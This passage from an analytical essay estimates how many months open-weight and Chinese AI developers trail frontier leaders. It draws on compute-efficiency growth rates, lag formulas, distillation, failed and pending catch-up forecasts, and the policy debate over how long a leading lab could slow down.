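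The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each capability level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a rate of 16× per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60×. The author expected a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. One reader, commenting on the analysis, found 16× to 26× reasonable for the falling cost of a benchmark score but too high for progress in methods.

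The table shows the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The last column adds growing budgets.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Source | Lag with constant budgets | Lag if both budgets grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 paper | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 6 months |
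| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

The constant-budget column overstates the lag for companies that buy more chips every year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows that fast too, it remains a tenth of the leader's current compute but soon reaches the amount the leader used for an older model. The lag is then ln 10 / ln(5r) years. At the lowest rate, the lag falls from 25 months to 10.

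The capability scores of Ho and colleagues provide a check on this. In their formula, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so a follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be about 8.4 months behind. The values of k from the different Llama generations give 6 to 10 months. Most lags measured in 2026 are near or below the bottom of that range, though CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is in the middle.

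None of the rates is reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the weaknesses, including some in its author's own work. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so there are few models to compare. Some lines drawn through a handful of them imply a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption alone could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Much of the measured progress may also have come from better training data. The Epoch AI author guesses a rate of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate and with constant budgets, the tenfold gap would take 12 months to close, with a range of 7 to 40 months.

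### What the formula leaves out

The constant-budget formula fits the real cases badly. Meta used more compute for Llama 3.1 405B than OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-4, so the formula predicts no lag, yet Meta took 16 months to catch up. The formula leaves out the time a developer needs to decide to compete, obtain chips, prepare data and finish a training run.

The formula predicts too long a lag for other cases. It would give R1's 4.3-month lag only if the compute needed fell about 600-fold a year. If Z.ai had 1/23 of OpenAI's compute, GLM-5.2's six-month lag would require a fall of more than 500-fold a year. Even with both budgets growing fivefold a year, the required fall is about 100-fold a year, faster than any of the four estimates in the table.

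These developers must have had help that the formula doesn't include. Some of it came from published papers and from seeing what the leader had achieved, and some may have come from training on the leader's outputs. If this distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by two thirds, for example, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about threefold. At a rate of 10, the lag with constant budgets then falls from 12 months to about six.

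The formula also assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. As Epoch AI reads the results, Transformers needed 6.3 times less compute than LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving factor by about 2.6. A leader with more compute than its followers would therefore gain more from a new method like this, even if it published every detail.

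Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. The other changes they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. But they trained only very small models and extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. Today's leaders and followers already use Transformers and know the Chinchilla law, so the finding is more useful for judging what a future breakthrough might do than for explaining why any current model is behind.

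### Reasons to expect a stable or shrinking lag

Competition may narrow the gap between developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models companies that divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many comparisons as possible. In one of its examples, a follower gains more than the leader from the same extra investment because a skill grows with the logarithm of one plus the amount invested. Raising an investment from 1 to 3 units adds 0.69 to the skill, while raising it from 10 to 12 adds only 0.17.

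Developers improved most where they trailed, according to data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, which records which models people use. The top ranks became more crowded, although each developer kept its own strengths. But diminishing returns don't close the gap if the leader keeps outspending the follower by a constant multiple. If returns are logarithmic, for example, a company that always invests ten times as much as its rival keeps roughly the same advantage. Voters may also miss differences between models on easy questions, so a leaderboard could look crowded even while the models diverge on harder skills.

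Developers can catch up more easily in some skills than in others. In early comments on open-weight models, Interconnects expected these models to stay close to the frontier in coding, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the answers. Elsewhere, Interconnects argued that Chinese laboratories can keep up on any test for which they can build a similar training environment. That would keep the measured lag short, but the measured lag would be a weaker guide to work that no public test resembles.

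Cloutier and colleagues make the most optimistic projection for followers. They describe the gap as a cycle in which a leader pulls ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out how to make one. They found that the catch-up time had halved before. If it halves again in the next era, open-weight developers will need about 2.4 months to catch up.

The pattern is fragile. The latest figure, 4.8 months, is for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests and took six months to match. Leaders have also released models more often, on average every 213 days in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Followers have not got any closer when the gap is measured by how many models the leaders released while the followers caught up. That number was about 2.4 in the first era (counting from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023), 2.2 in the second and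 2.9 in the third.

### Reasons to expect a growing lag

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the difference. They could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead, and Epoch AI expects the richer laboratories to be at least as good at that. It doubts that copying methods and training on outputs can offset a tenfold gap, but acknowledges that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this.

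The argument gives more reason to doubt that followers will take the lead than to doubt that they will stay close. A follower that remains a fixed distance behind in compute can stay several months behind indefinitely. The lag grows only if the difference in compute widens. Chip supply could widen it, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese models would narrow much within two or three years. It was uncertain about what would happen after that, because China may learn to make more of its own chips.

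Leaders may also use their models to speed up their own research. When Epoch AI wrote, it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both developers' compute budgets grow fivefold a year while their efficiency grows sixfold. The follower is then about eight months behind, whether we measure the lag backward (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) or forward (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). If AI then doubles the speed of the leader's progress in methods, to 36-fold a year, and the follower learns none of the new methods, the backward-looking lag grows to only about nine and a half months after a year, because the leader passed the follower's level so quickly. The forward-looking lag grows to more than 14 months,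 because the follower is still improving at its old speed, so anyone tracking only the usual backward-looking lag would miss most of the change.

Unreleased models would hide even more of the gap. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about their dangerous capabilities, and that Kimi K3 had caught up with an older generation. This was partly speculation about models that nobody outside the companies could test. If it's right, the lag will appear to jump when the companies release those models, although the real gap opened earlier.

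A company's forecast can also be an argument for policy. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, depend on whether the United States closes gaps in its chip controls and acts against distillation. If it does, Anthropic projects an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other scenario, Anthropic describes an "authoritarian triumph" built on American compute. Anthropic would gain commercially from the measures it recommends. Its projected lead is well above the lags measured in 2026, but within the range the simple formula gives for a tenfold advantage with constant budgets.

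### The forecast for 3 December 2026

At least one forecast has already reached its target date. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) used the main index of Artificial Analysis to measure how far the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models since 2024. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after the paper was written.

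It did not happen. By Raschka's reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on that day, although he used a different index from the same company. The model trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on the main index, which had changed in the meantime.

Dborin did not take the date very seriously. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the fall in the main index's lag came from coding, where the lag dropped from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, it grew moderately. The average across the 18 benchmarks is therefore a better guide than the main index.

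Another series shows how a starting point can create a trend. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a lag of 9.8 months on the Artificial Analysis index when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. V3 had the longest lag in the series, so a line that starts there will slope downwards. V3 came just after OpenAI's reasoning models had moved the frontier, and it was DeepSeek's last major release before R1. Much of the later fall was therefore a recovery from one jump by the leaders, but a straight line makes it look like a permanent trend.

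Other forecasts have not yet been resolved, and they disagree in the same way. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the same method gave no crossing on the ECI. It also projected that Moonshot would reach Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score around 23 December 2026 (90% interval: 7 November to 22 February) and that Z.ai would do so about a week later. scaling01 made these projections before the safeguards against distillation and the limit on renting chips, both of which people at the two companies now blame for delays. A late result would therefore not necessarily mean that the trend line was wrong when he drew it.

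Trend lines have also underestimated progress. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast of the frontier made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, because nobody's data yet included reasoning models. They chose that date as a hard test. Forecasting the lag requires one trend line for the leaders and another for the followers, and a new method usually changes the leaders' trend first.

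### How long could a leader slow down?

In September 2026 these estimates became part of a political argument. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for developers to slow down, but said that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers who don't slow down will pull ahead. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible", to leave more room for caution. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he had accepted the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone.

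If the leaders stopped making progress and open-weight developers kept gaining about 14 ECI points a year, the open-weight developers would close the 8-point gap of early 2026 in about seven months. If the leaders continued at half speed, closing the gap would take about 14 months. In both cases, the leaders would give up about seven months of progress before being caught.

This probably underestimates how long the leaders could slow down, because followers depend partly on leaders. Two of Epoch AI's three routes, copying methods and training on outputs, stop working once there is nothing new to copy. Followers would then have to explore more on their own. But a pause would also give them time to buy chips and hire people. Nobody has observed a long pause by all the leaders, so there is no evidence on which effect would be larger.

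Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied in ChinaTalk that nobody had said how large a lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States could slow down without falling behind, and none had a clear answer. She argues that if the only target is a larger lead, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

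Qian thinks this reasoning persists more because of fear than evidence. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, so people point to other Chinese strengths, which she considers irrelevant or exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so Chinese and American companies train mostly on the same text.

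Her evidence is a good answer to claims that China is about to win, but it doesn't remove Amodei's limit. A lead of a few months is real but too short for a long pause. Amodei also has a reason to want a margin, since estimates of the lead for 2026 range from about two to ten months and a government can't know in advance which is right. But wanting some margin is different from wanting the largest possible lead, and he doesn't say how much slowing a lead of a given size would allow.

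Converting compute directly into time would allow a much longer slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's compute advantage at about tenfold and equates this with one to two years. With constant budgets, the formula gives the same range for rates between roughly 3 and 10. But Chinese budgets have been growing too, and Chinese developers learn from American models. A government that relied on this conversion to slow its companies by two years would be doing so when, on most tests, their rivals are less than ten months behind.
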